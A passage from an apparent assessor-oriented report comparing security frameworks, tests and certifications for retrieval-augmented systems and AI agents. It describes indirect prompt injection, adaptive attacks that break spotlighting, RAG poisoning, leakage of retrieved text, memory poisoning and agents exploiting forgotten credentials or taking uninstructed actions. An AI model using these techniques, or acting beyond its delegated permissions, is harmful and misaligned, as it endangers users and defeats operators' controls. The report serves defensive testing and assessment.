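A third flaw shows that a control can be present and still fail in some configurations. Vulners' *CVE-2026-54019 Open WebUI* describes a self-hosted AI platform whose developers had added access checks on collections of documents. In versions before 0.9.6, users could still bypass the checks if the platform ran Milvus in multitenancy mode, in which several tenants share the database. An assessor who tested another configuration could have found the checks working and reported the control as satisfied, so the assessment report should name the configuration tested as well as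 the version.

A search can also leak information without returning a forbidden passage. Suppose an assistant finds the five closest passages in the whole index and then removes any the user isn't allowed to read. An employee asks about redundancies at the Bristol office and gets five passages from old newsletters. The same question about the Leeds office returns none. The employee has read nothing confidential but can guess that there are restricted documents about redundancies in Leeds. According to HackerDNA, many systems search the whole index before they apply access rights, and the number of results, their scores and the response time can reveal information. SC Media reports OWASP's warning that customers may be able to infer what is in one another's documents even when authentication works.

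Applying permissions before the search removes the clue in the number of results. It may not remove differences in timing, since a shared index can take longer to search when another customer has added many similar documents. A tester can check all of these clues at once:

1. Ask a fixed set of questions from an ordinary account and record the number of results, their scores and the response times.
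2. Add restricted documents on the same subjects to another customer's area.
3. Ask the questions again several times and look for any consistent change.

A change is a leak if it does not also appear when the added documents are on unrelated subjects. Testers can run this test without access to the code. It makes OWASP's recommendation of "strict logical and access partitioning" much easier to assess, because the tester no longer has to decide what counts as strict.

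Caches need the same treatment. CSA's audit steps for AIS-14 are unusually detailed on caches. They also cover stored embeddings and side-channel attacks that use cache timing, but someone still has to run the timing test.

There are few measured failure rates for this stage. A list of known flaws shows that permission checks fail in some real products, but not how common the failures are across products. The missing rates matter less than they do for poisoning, because it is clear whether each user should have access to each file, and an assessor can test the system under review directly.

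### Insertion into the prompt

NIST's taxonomy and AI 600-1 both describe indirect prompt injection, and AI 600-1 suggests red-teaming (having people attack the system on purpose) to assess resistance to it. OWASP gives prompt injection its own entry. Invicti adds that in retrieval systems, an instruction in a document store persists after a conversation ends and can affect everyone whose question brings up that document.

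The relevant CSA control, AIS-15, calls for mechanisms that let the model "clearly distinguish" users' instructions from data and system instructions. The audit steps list several ways to mark the boundary, such as delimiters around user content, structured formats like JSON or XML, and messages labelled by role. An auditor can check that these are in place, but the control sets no success rate for judging whether the model clearly distinguishes these inputs in practice.

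Hines and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) tested markings that help a model recognise untrusted text as data in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. One version inserts a special character between all the words of an untrusted passage, so that every part of it is marked. Spotlighting cut the attack success rate from over 50% to under 2%, a measured benefit that few other recommendations for retrieval systems can match.

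The attacks in that test did not adapt to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, including spotlighting, with methods that kept adjusting to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. Marking untrusted text is still worth doing, because it takes little effort and stops careless attackers. But an assessor should not treat a completed AIS-15 checklist as evidence that injection is under control. According to HackerDNA, OWASP concedes in the 2026 list that there is no reliable way to prevent prompt injection, so CSA's word "clearly" seems optimistic.

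Marking also does not protect against false passages. The texts in *PoisonedRAG* need no instructions, so a model that treats every retrieved passage strictly as data can still base its answer on them. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang et al., 2024) proposes a different defence. The model answers the question separately from each passage, and software then combines the answers so that a few bad passages cannot decide the result. If one passage in ten is poisoned, the other nine can outweigh it, but if the attacker has planted five texts and the search returns only five passages, all five may be poisoned. The method therefore depends on how many passages the search returns and how many genuine documents cover the subject. It is more specific than any mitigation in OWASP's 2025 entry, and an assessor could reasonably suggest it for questions where a wrong answer would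 have serious consequences.

### Output

A retrieval system's answer can leak the retrieved text, repeat a planted falsehood or be harmful in some other way. In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (2024), Qi and colleagues attacked 25 customised versions of ChatGPT whose makers had given them documents to search. All 25 leaked some of the text within two queries. With 100 queries, the researchers extracted 41% of a 77,000-word book and 3% of a collection of about 1.57 million words. The 3% was the larger leak, at about 47,000 words compared with 32,000.

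Permission checks do not solve this problem if users may ask about a document but should not be able to copy all of it, as with a publisher's archive. Filters for suspicious wording may not solve it either, since Nouyep and colleagues cite work in which harmless-looking questions extracted knowledge from a system. OWASP recommends detailed, unalterable logs of retrieval, which would at least let a company notice that one account had fetched half the archive. Few people seem to have measured how quickly companies notice. A tester could find out by extracting text at a steady rate and recording when, if ever, an alarm goes off.

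The audit steps for AIS-10, CSA's control on output validation, deal mainly with unsafe content, harmful actions and output that could attack other software. A false answer can pass all of these checks. AI 600-1 suggests reviewing the sources and citations in a system's answers, which is more relevant, but a poisoned answer can cite its source correctly. The reviewer still has to judge whether the source can be trusted, which means finding out who was able to write it.

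OWASP also warns that retrieval can change how a model behaves. Its example is a user who feels overwhelmed by student debt and gets correct but unsympathetic advice once the model starts answering from documents. OWASP suggests monitoring for this loss of empathy, but experiments have found a more serious change. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) compared 11 models with and without retrieval. According to a summary by Nouyep and colleagues, 8 of the 11 produced more unsafe output with retrieval, even when the documents were safe. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers to harmful questions rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. An assessor who followed OWASP's example would therefore measure empathy when the greater concern is unsafe output. Safety results from before a model was connected to documents may no longer apply, so the tester should repeat the safety tests on the complete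 system.

### Coverage by stage

According to Invicti, an appendix to OWASP's 2026 list maps the list's ten risks to nine other frameworks, including CSA's matrix and AI 600-1. The mapping helps an assessor find related text, but one entry, on vectors and embeddings, spans most of the pipeline, so a match does not show that the other framework covers every stage. OWASP has a separate guide to data security, which it says covers the data layer from training sets to prompts and outputs (OWASP, 2026).

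A retrieval system's design can add risks that a list written for text-based systems misses. Nouyep and colleagues found one risk that arises only when the system builds a graph of facts from its documents, and four that arise only when it also retrieves images or other media.

The table lists the most specific material each document offers for each stage. For AISVS, it lists the chapters closest in subject to that stage. ISO/IEC 27090:2026 has no column because it offers only advice and its published scope does not specifically address retrieval.

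| Stage | OWASP, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (2025 text) | NIST AI 100-2e2025 | NIST AI 600-1 | CSA AI Controls Matrix 1.1 | OWASP AISVS 1.0 | Experimental record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source documents | Names poisoning; suggests trusted sources and audits | Names poisoned knowledge bases | Suggests verifying that retrieval data are grounded | Control on data poisoning | Testable, but for training data (chapter 1) | Five planted texts gave about 90% success; weaker on expanded datasets |
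| Ingestion | Names hidden text; suggests validation | No separate class | Nothing specific to this stage | Control on input validation (AIS-09) | Testable (chapters 2 and 8) | Many attacks; little on what each check contributes |
| Embeddings and vector store | Names inversion; no specific mitigation | No separate class | No specific action | Control on caches, including embeddings (AIS-14) | Testable (chapter 8) | 92% of short texts recovered exactly |
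| Search and access rights | Names leaks between users; suggests permission-aware stores | No separate class | No specific action | Controls on authorisation (IAM-15) and caches (AIS-14) | Testable (chapters 5 and 8) | Serious flaws in real products; few rates |
| Insertion into the prompt | Gives one scenario; prompt injection has its own entry | Names indirect injection; suggests mitigations | Names indirect injection; suggests red-teaming | Control on separating instructions from data (AIS-15) | Testable (chapter 2) | Marking works against fixed attacks, poorly against adaptive ones |
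| Output | Names changed behaviour; suggests monitoring | Names leaks and false summaries | Suggests reviewing sources and citations | Control on output validation (AIS-10) | Testable (chapter 7) | 41% of a book extracted; more unsafe answers in 8 of 11 models |

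## What the documents cover for AI agents

An agent that searches documents has all the weaknesses of a retrieval system. It also has tools for taking actions, permissions that a person has delegated to it, and memory that can outlast the task. It sometimes works with other agents, and it may take different steps each time it does the same job. For example, a purchasing agent might read suppliers' emails, compare quotes, remember which suppliers were reliable, and place orders through the company's account. It might then ask a second agent, in the finance department, to pay the invoices.

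OWASP's Agentic Top 10 is the best-known document about AI agents. Its entries, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, are, in order, goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents (OWASP, 2025).

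MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in February 2025, is a threat modelling method. An analyst divides a system into seven layers and looks for threats within and across them. The layers range from the underlying model up to the "agent ecosystem", where agents interact with people and one another. MAESTRO sets no requirements, so the analysis produces a list of things to test.

The newest of these documents is the Agent Control Standard, which OWASP announced in September 2026 as a donation to its project. It is meant to extend OWASP's existing guidance towards enforcement by software that checks an agent's actions as they happen. The announcement included no test results, so the standard provides controls to try but is not yet evidence that they work.

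### Tool use

The Excessive Agency entry in OWASP's list for language models covers three ways an agent can be given too much power. A purchasing agent has too many functions if it only needs to read email but its mail connector can also send and delete it. It has too many permissions if the connector's account can open every mailbox in the company, and too much freedom if it can place an order of any size on its own.

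An assessor can find all three without attacking the agent, by comparing its tools, account rights and approval rules with its tasks. The result limits the harm a successful injection could do, however often injection succeeds.

The Agentic Top 10 adds cases in which the agent misuses a tool it needs (ASI02), loads a tool that someone has tampered with (ASI04) or runs code that nobody intended (ASI05). *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) calls the general problem "policy-level remote code execution". An attacker who steers the model's decisions can do much of what malicious code could do, even if no tool's code has a flaw that a conventional vulnerability scan could find.

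It is easy to overrate human approval, the usual remedy for risky actions. Nguyen and colleagues describe a window that asks the user to approve "Schedule follow-up emails". That phrase stands for five tool calls, including a query of a database with 50,000 customer records. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, warns of "consent fatigue", in which agents ask so often that people click "allow" without reading. The post compares this to a login attack in which a thief sends approval requests to someone's phone until the owner accepts one.

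An auditor who only checked that an approval step existed would record it as present in both cases. A tester could instead mix 20 orders that break the company's rules into two weeks of real requests, count how many of the 20 the reviewers approve, and stop those orders before they reach a supplier. If the reviewers approve 15, the company would probably do better to ask for approval less often, and only for large orders.

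AISVS has the most testable material here, in its chapters on agents and on the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP's elicitation feature lets software ask the user for more information during a task. NIST points out that an agent could use it to obtain a password, and that the protocol includes a warning against requesting sensitive information this way. The warning alone does not prevent such requests, so a tester should send one and check whether the user's software blocks it.

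### Delegated identity and permissions

If the purchasing agent logs in with a buyer's password, the company's records will show that the buyer placed every order, so nobody can later tell which orders the agent placed. OWASP covers this under ASI03, but NIST has gone into more detail.

NIST's August post criticises sharing people's credentials with agents, giving agents permanent keys, granting them broad access, and running them under a local user's account. It recommends existing standards as a starting point. OAuth 2.0 lets a user delegate limited access without handing over a password, and SPIFFE gives each piece of software its own identity. Many keys and tokens work for anyone who holds them. With DPoP, another standard, the holder of a token must also prove possession of a secret key. An assessor can check whether a stolen token would work by copying the agent's token to another machine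 and trying to use it there.

Delegation gets harder when one agent passes work to another. The finance agent should receive authority to pay one invoice without inheriting all of the purchasing agent's permissions. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as a way to carry the context of a request along the chain so that authority shrinks as it passes from agent to agent. A reader commented on the post that every authorisation in a chain can be valid while the work drifts away from what the user originally approved. A buyer might ask for ten laptops and also get a three-year support contract, even though the agent had permission for each step. To detect this, someone has to compare the final order with the original request.

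NIST's identity project began with a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*, the paper excludes retrieval-augmented generation and applications that consist only of a language model. Anyone assessing an agent that searches documents therefore needs other guidance for the search.

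The paper drew more than 600 responses, which informed the ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Its permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to attempt, and it should leave a record that it cannot alter. The tenets depend on one another. In a "confused deputy" attack, for example, someone with few access rights tricks a program with more rights into acting for them. Stopping this attack requires delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions together.

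The project is still at an early stage. Its page on the website of NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs it, is titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* and lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". The centre has released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, but not the draft project description. The final product will be a practice guide with example systems built from commercial technology. Organisations can copy these examples, but the guide will not set requirements for them to meet.

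NIST also acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. An assessor who uses the tenets as criteria will therefore record some shortcomings that no supplier can yet fix. It would be fairer to list these separately from failures to use what is already available, such as an agent logging in with a person's password.

### Memory

OWASP's ASI06 covers poisoning of an agent's memory and context, and AISVS covers memory in the same chapter as vector databases. MAESTRO places such attacks mainly in its data operations layer. NIST's agent projects have so far focused on identity and incidents.

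When agents share a memory, an instruction that one saves can reach the others. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a research agent that stores the instruction "always include security analysis in all responses". When the session resumes, the agents for analysis, reporting and charts load the same context and all do a lot of extra work. The instruction looks harmless, so a filter for hostile wording might well let it through.

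A false claim can be even harder to catch. For example, the purchasing agent might read an email from Northgate Supplies and save the note "Northgate Supplies is pre-approved." Nguyen and colleagues also describe how software condenses the experience of several agents into shared "standard" practice, after which nobody can trace a particular belief to its source.

An assessor can test persistence with a harmless marker:

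1. Email the agent an instruction to write the word "heron" in the notes of every order.
2. Delete the email and end the session.
3. Start new tasks, including some from another user's account, and look for the word.
4. Ask the operator to find the stored entry, say where it came from and remove it.

The last step is worth timing because guidance on validating what goes into memory helps only with the bad entries it catches, and the operator has to be able to clean up after the rest.

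### Communication between agents

OWASP's ASI07 covers messages between agents, and ASI08 covers failures that spread from one agent to the next. OWASP's guidance includes cryptographic authentication, which lets a finance agent, for example, confirm that a message came from the purchasing agent and was not altered on the way.

An authenticated agent can still be compromised. If a malicious email deceives the purchasing agent, that agent's payment request will carry a valid signature. The finance agent therefore needs its own check, for example, that each invoice matches a recorded order and stays below a limit. MAESTRO helps find such cases because analysts using it look for attack paths across layers, such as from an email, through a stored note, to another agent's payment.

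Agents can also remove the information that a recipient would need to be suspicious. In another case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, one agent fetches a legal document, a second summarises it and drops the citations, and a third makes a decision from the summary. The third agent therefore receives the outside text as a summary from another agent.

Testing agents in pairs can understate the risk. Suppose a compromised agent has a 20% chance of making any one other agent carry out a harmful instruction, and it sends the instruction to five agents. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one carries it out is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Agents that run on the same model will probably fail together more often, which lowers that figure but makes it more likely that all five carry out the instruction. A tester should therefore plant the hostile text where an outsider could and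 measure what happens at the end of the chain.

### Behaviour that varies between runs

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, and tools return different results at different times, so the same request can lead an agent to take different steps. NIST's August post warns that agents may unpredictably try several ways to reach a goal, and that even an agent with narrow permissions may gain broader ones by exploiting a flaw or finding a forgotten credential.

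The Agentic Top 10 has no entry for behavior that varies between runs. The closest is rogue agents (ASI10), but an agent's behavior can vary without the agent having gone rogue. The practical difficulty is sampling, as with the document assistant's restricted files, except that the tester has to repeat the same task. An agent that breaks a rule in 2% of runs will pass 20 tests in a row about 67% of the time, and a tester needs 149 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%. At 500 tasks a day, a 2% rate would mean ten failures daily. A criterion for an agent should therefore include a number of runs. NIST's tests of agent hijacking support this, since repeated attempts raised the hijacking success rate.

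Controls outside the model put a fixed limit on some consequences of an agent's behaviour, though the behaviour itself stays as variable as before. For example, software that holds large orders for a manager's approval does so whichever path the agent took. This is why deterministic access decisions matter in NIST's tenets.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers cases in which the limits fail. It was written by three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and sets out ten voluntary practices, from technical controls and monitoring to shutdown and public reporting. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

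Its central term is a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* highlights the word "uninstructed". An action that results from prompt injection counts as instructed, because an attacker directed it. An unauthorised payment by the purchasing agent would therefore be an ordinary cyberattack if a hostile email caused it, and could be a control incident if not. Responders often won't know the cause at first, so an assessor should check whether the logs preserve everything the agent read before it acted.

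Parnes (2026), an executive at a security vendor, objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices neglect identities and tokens. The practices do call for least-privilege access, but the objection is still reasonable for a third party whose systems a runaway agent enters with a valid token. That company did not design the agent's controls and may see only a login that looks legitimate.

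| What agents add | Agentic Top 10 | Other OWASP documents | MAESTRO | NIST, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | ASI02, ASI04, ASI05 | Excessive Agency; AISVS chapters on agents and MCP | Agent ecosystem layer | Warnings on approval fatigue; single-agent overlay proposed |
| Delegated identity | ASI03 | Excessive Agency; AISVS chapters on access control and agents | Agent ecosystem layer | Ten tenets; practice guide planned |
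| Memory | ASI06 | AISVS chapter on memory and vector databases | Data operations layer | No separate project |
| Communication between agents | ASI07, ASI08 | AISVS chapter on agents | Agent ecosystem layer; threats across layers | Multi-agent overlay proposed |
| Variation between runs | No separate entry; ASI10 is closest | No separate AISVS chapter | Monitoring, in the evaluation and observability layer | Practices for uninstructed actions |

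### How far NIST has got

The planned control overlays would probably help assessors more than NIST's other agent projects, because assessors already have a procedure for producing findings from SP 800-53 controls. According to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, overlays include both controls and supplementary guidance, so an overlay for agents could, for instance, specify whose permissions an agent should have when it works for two people at once.

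NIST's control overlays for single agents and for groups of agents have not been written yet. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed them as "proposed use cases" on 20 October 2026, 14 months after the concept paper. The project's stated focus is the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users, so the overlays may do little about an agent that stays within its permissions but buys the wrong thing.

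Until the overlays appear, an assessor can tailor the catalogue directly. AC-6 (least privilege), IA-9 (identification and authentication of services) and AU-10 (non-repudiation, or proof of who did what) all fit the purchasing agent. The assessor must record how each control applies, since another assessor might reasonably interpret the controls differently.

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) is broader and mostly concerns how standards will be developed. Its three parts are support for industry-led standards, support for open protocols, and research into agent authentication and security evaluation. To support industry-led standards, NIST will produce gap analyses and voluntary guidelines. The initiative's aims include security, wide adoption of agents, and US technological dominance, which can conflict when a safeguard makes a product slower or less convenient.

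When NIST launched the initiative on 17 February 2026, it invited responses by 9 March to a request for information on agent security. It also announced that listening sessions on barriers to adoption in particular sectors would begin in April. The initiative's page of 18 February contains plans and deadlines but no requirement that an assessor could apply. The centre in charge, then called CAISI and now CAISSI, has since helped write the October incident practices.

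MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its guide to incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST may also revise its guidance on logs, which would help establish what the purchasing agent had read before it paid.

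### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

Nguyen and colleagues submitted their study to NIST in response to the request for information. They wrote it for Crew Scaler, an organisation then applying for nonprofit status, and describe it as the first empirical comparison of security frameworks for multi-agent systems.

The researchers began with an 86-chapter technical description of such systems. They then used a generative AI model to go through the components and propose about 1,700 candidate threats, explaining why each differed from those already documented for single models. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed the candidates and revised or removed the weak ones, and the researchers organised the results into 193 main items in nine categories. They scored 16 frameworks on every item, giving 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage, and 3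 for a direct and specific mitigation.

"Coverage" in the study is the share of items with a score of 2 or 3. The OWASP Agentic Security Initiative, the group behind the Agentic Top 10, came first with 65.3%. These were the four highest results:

| Framework | Items scored 2 or 3 | Items scored 3 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | 65.3% | 14.5% | 1.80 |
| Generative AI toolkit of the US Defense Department's digital and AI office (CDAO) | 62.2% | 4.7% | 1.67 |
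| ATFAA-SHIELD, a threat model and set of defences for agents | 62.2% | 3.1% | 1.65 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% | 1.63 |

A framework from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was next with 50.8%, followed by NIST's AI Risk Management Framework with 48.7%. A set of responsible AI guidelines from the US Defense Innovation Unit was lowest, with 6.2%.

Most of this coverage is indirect. OWASP has a direct mitigation for only 28 of the 193 items, and ATLAS rises from fourth place to second if only direct mitigations count. A score of 2 can also be generous, since even a framework as general as NIST's counts as covering 94 threats to groups of agents.

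Non-determinism, the study's name for behaviour that varies between runs, was the least covered category, with a mean of 1.231 across all 16 frameworks. Data leakage (1.340) and the exploitation of trust between agents (1.369) had the next lowest means. Memory poisoning had the highest, 1.578. Every framework scored 1 on five items. Two of these concern variation in specialised planning methods, Monte Carlo tree search and hierarchical task networks, which agents that only run a model in a loop don't use. A third, "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", is a catch-all, so a framework probably couldn't offer a specific mitigation for it.

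The abstract also includes the claim that no framework "achieves majority coverage of any single category", which cannot be right as it stands. A framework that covered at most half of every category could cover at most 96 of the 193 items, but OWASP covers 126.

The category averages lead to the same conclusion. OWASP's mean on the 19 identity items is 2.16, or 41 points in total. If every item scored the minimum of 1, the total would be 19. Each item can add at most two points to that, so at least 11 of the 19 items, a majority, must have scored 2 or 3 to make up the other 22 points. By the same calculation, OWASP covers at least 11 of the 21 items on tools and 9 of the 16 on memory.

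The caption to a chart of the category means suggests the intended claim. It sets a mean of 1.6 as the threshold at which "a majority of frameworks provide meaningful coverage", and no category reaches it. The abstract seems to present this finding about the frameworks as a group as if it applied to each one.

Even the corrected claim is shaky, because a mean of 1.6 doesn't show whether a majority of frameworks covered an item. If 9 of the 16 frameworks scored 2 on an item and the rest scored 1, the mean would be only 1.56, even though a majority covered it. If 5 scored 3 and the rest scored 1, the mean would be 1.63, even though less than a third covered it. The figures do support the claim that coverage averaged over all 16 frameworks was low in every category.

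The threat list also has problems. The abstract refers to validation by "domain experts", but the method section describes an initial review by one person. One of the ten parts of the technical description covered an NVIDIA framework, and several threats concern NVIDIA products, so the list may fit users of that company's technology better than others. The model also had instructions to keep its threats distinct from those in NIST's publications, including the AI Risk Management Framework. Scoring that framework on the remaining threats puts it at a disadvantage, so its 48.7% is not an estimate of how much of agent security it addresses.

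Each item counts equally, however likely or harmful the threat. Non-determinism has 34 items and injection has 7, so perfect advice on injection would add at most 3.6 percentage points to a framework's coverage. Some items are also very broad. One on memory and sessions has 11 sub-entries, ranging from poisoned context to the cost of storing long conversations, but a framework gets a single score for all of them. Other entries are hardly about security, such as one describing customers who notice a change of tone because annotators in different regions trained different agents.

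In describing their scoring, Nguyen and colleagues do not say how many scorers there were or how often they agreed, which matters for the close results. They rank the CDAO toolkit first in the development and operation phases. Their averages imply that it beat OWASP by 54 points to 53 in development and by 180 to 179 in operation. If one scorer changed one item by one point, either lead could become a tie. A change that small could not explain the far larger gap between OWASP and the Defense Innovation Unit.

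The scores also measure how relevant a text is, not what happens when someone follows it. A document could earn a 3 for recommending that developers mark untrusted text, even though adaptive attacks have since broken that defence. Nguyen and colleagues describe their threats as plausible but not necessarily confirmed in any product. The list is best used as a source of ideas for tests. A team that runs several agents could pick the items that fit its design, see which documents address them, and then try the attacks.

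### Other gap analyses

The gaps found in a document depend on the list it is compared against, so a coverage figure means little without that list. In Bregkou's crosswalk, AIUC-1 lacks many of CSA's objectives, mainly because it leaves general IT security to other standards. AIUC-1 might do much better against a list like that of Nguyen and colleagues, which deliberately omits familiar threats.

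Koch and Wellbrock's illustrative ratings of ISO and NIST documents were low for run-time control. This roughly agrees with the weak scores for non-determinism, since run-time monitoring and enforcement are the main ways to deal with unpredictable behaviour. The Agent Control Standard is meant to fill the same gap.

NIST has gathered its evidence from people who work with these systems. According to MeriTalk, more than 400 participants joined the workshop that informed the incident road map. They worried that agents could fail faster than human responders can react, that responders would not be able to see into deployed systems, and that it was unclear which vendor was responsible for what. A company can act on these concerns now by agreeing with its vendors on who can stop an agent and who keeps the logs.

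The analyses diverge most on identity. It is OWASP's highest-scoring category in the study, with a mean of 2.16, while NIST reports widespread credential sharing and standards that do not yet fully meet its tenets. Both findings can be correct, because a document can give clear advice that few companies follow or that current products cannot fully implement. A company that chose OWASP's guidance for its high identity score would still have to check whether its own agents share credentials.

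## What certificates and compliance records show about security

A buyer can rarely check a supplier's agents this closely and often accepts a certificate instead. A certificate is a third party's formal statement that an organisation or product met certain requirements within a stated scope. How much it should reassure the buyer depends on what the third party examined and on whether organisations that meet the requirements suffer fewer compromises than those that don't.

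### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the management system an organisation uses to govern its AI. A software company's management system might include an AI risk policy, a risk assessment for each product and a procedure for handling reports of flaws. An auditor can confirm that these exist and that staff follow them. The company can still conform to the standard if its risk assessment for a chatbot rates prompt injection as likely and the responsible manager has formally accepted the remaining risk.

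A certificate applies only within its scope. A company with ten AI products may have put only two of them in scope, and someone buying one of the other eight learns little from the certificate.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. An accredited certification body first reviews the management system's documents and design, then evaluates how well the system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with annual surveillance audits.

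Auditors work from samples because there are too many records to read them all. Suppose a company has 400 AI risk assessments, of which 20 are badly out of date. An auditor who reads 20 at random has about a 35% chance of seeing none of the bad ones. Auditors often choose records by judgement instead, which works better if they know where to expect problems, but worse if the company influences the choice. Most of the sampled records describe how the company manages AI. They may include a penetration test report, but auditors do not have to attack the product themselves.

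ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for certifiers. According to its scope, it adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and helps certifiers show that they are competent, consistent and reliable when they audit against ISO/IEC 42001. This should reduce the risk that an auditor who knows only office IT signs off an AI risk assessment without understanding it. ISO/IEC 42006 makes the certificate more trustworthy, but the audit still covers the management system, not the product's resistance to attack.

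### STAR for AI, from self-assessment to audit

The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI programme is more closely tied to security, because it uses the AI Controls Matrix as its criterion. The Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes two levels. At Level 1, a company publishes its own answers to the matrix's questionnaire, with no third-party audit. Insurers have long experience with such questionnaires, and in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a plan for insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) observe that policyholders often answer them incorrectly, whether by mistake or on purpose.

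A company can add a badge to its Level 1 listing through Valid-AI-ted, a tool that uses a language model to score questionnaire answers. When CSA launched the tool for its cloud questionnaire, CSA's chief executive said that companies would get feedback on each control within minutes, and that members could submit as often as they liked while others could resubmit ten times (Reavis (2025), in *Valid-AI-ted*). CSA extended the tool to the AI questionnaire in November 2025.

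Automated scoring helps a buyer comparing 50 suppliers catch empty answers without reading thousands of responses. But it measures the quality of an answer, so a company that gets a low score for a vague answer can write a more detailed one without changing its product. The tool cannot detect whether the new answer is false because it has no access to the company's systems.

Level 2 involves outside auditors, though their role has changed. The first version, which opened on 20 November 2025, required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and a Valid-AI-ted score. Independent auditors therefore assessed the company for the ISO certificate, while software scored its answers on AI security. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) also allowed a company to answer "YES" for a control with minor gaps if it documented them with a repair plan and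 a target date. This is a sensible way to encourage candour, but a buyer who counts only the "YES" answers will miss the gaps.

In March 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) published rules for auditors to assess the matrix itself. CSA's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026) covers assessments that certifiers do as part of an ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 audit. Its companion, *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026), introduces a maturity model for scoring how effectively an organisation implements and manages its controls. A company can now reach Level 2 through ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, or both, or through SOC 2, a report by accountants on a service company's controls.

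A buyer who sees "STAR for AI Level 2" should check the listing's date and how the company earned it, because a listing from November 2025 could rest on an audit of the management system plus a machine-scored questionnaire. Under the 2026 rules, a certifier must also assess the AI controls. Even then, a high maturity score shows only that a company runs its controls in an orderly way, and it could still have a weak injection filter.

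### AIUC-1 and the place of technical tests

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 for individual AI agents. The scheme has more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes an assessment that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps and helps the company fix them, then tests the agent in production against hostile scenarios such as prompt injection, data leakage and unsafe tool calls. An audit of the evidence follows. Sigman works for Schellman, the first accredited auditor, so he has an interest in the scheme.

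Trout and colleagues compare how far four documents depend on test results. ISO/IEC 42001 and STAR for AI both require reliability testing but set no score that a system must reach, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework only recommends such testing. Only AIUC-1 requires a system to reach set scores to be certified, in tests that AIUC runs every quarter. Trout and two co-authors work for AIUC. They disclose this and list disadvantages of their own scheme, such as its rigidity. Their distinction between requiring tests and requiring set scores is sound. They compare it to the difference between checking that a car has brakes and checking that it stops within a certain distance.

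| Scheme | Who checks | What they check | Technical testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Accredited certifier | Management system, within a stated scope | Required of the organisation; no score to reach |
| STAR for AI Level 1 | The company itself | Its own answers on the AI Controls Matrix | No independent test |
| Level 1 with Valid-AI-ted | Software | Quality of those answers | No independent test |
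| STAR for AI Level 2, 2026 rules | Certifier or accountant | AI controls, alongside an ISO or SOC 2 engagement | Required of the organisation; no score to reach |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC and an accredited auditor | A particular agent and the controls around it | AIUC tests every quarter; the agent must reach set scores |

A pass in AIUC-1 is therefore more direct evidence about an agent than a pass in the other schemes, but only for the version that AIUC tested. If a company updates its agent every week, a quarterly test covers about one version in thirteen. An update between tests might add a tool that nobody has tested.

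Zeltser, a security executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the scheme does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. A company could certify a version that only reads a calendar and sell one that also sends email. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

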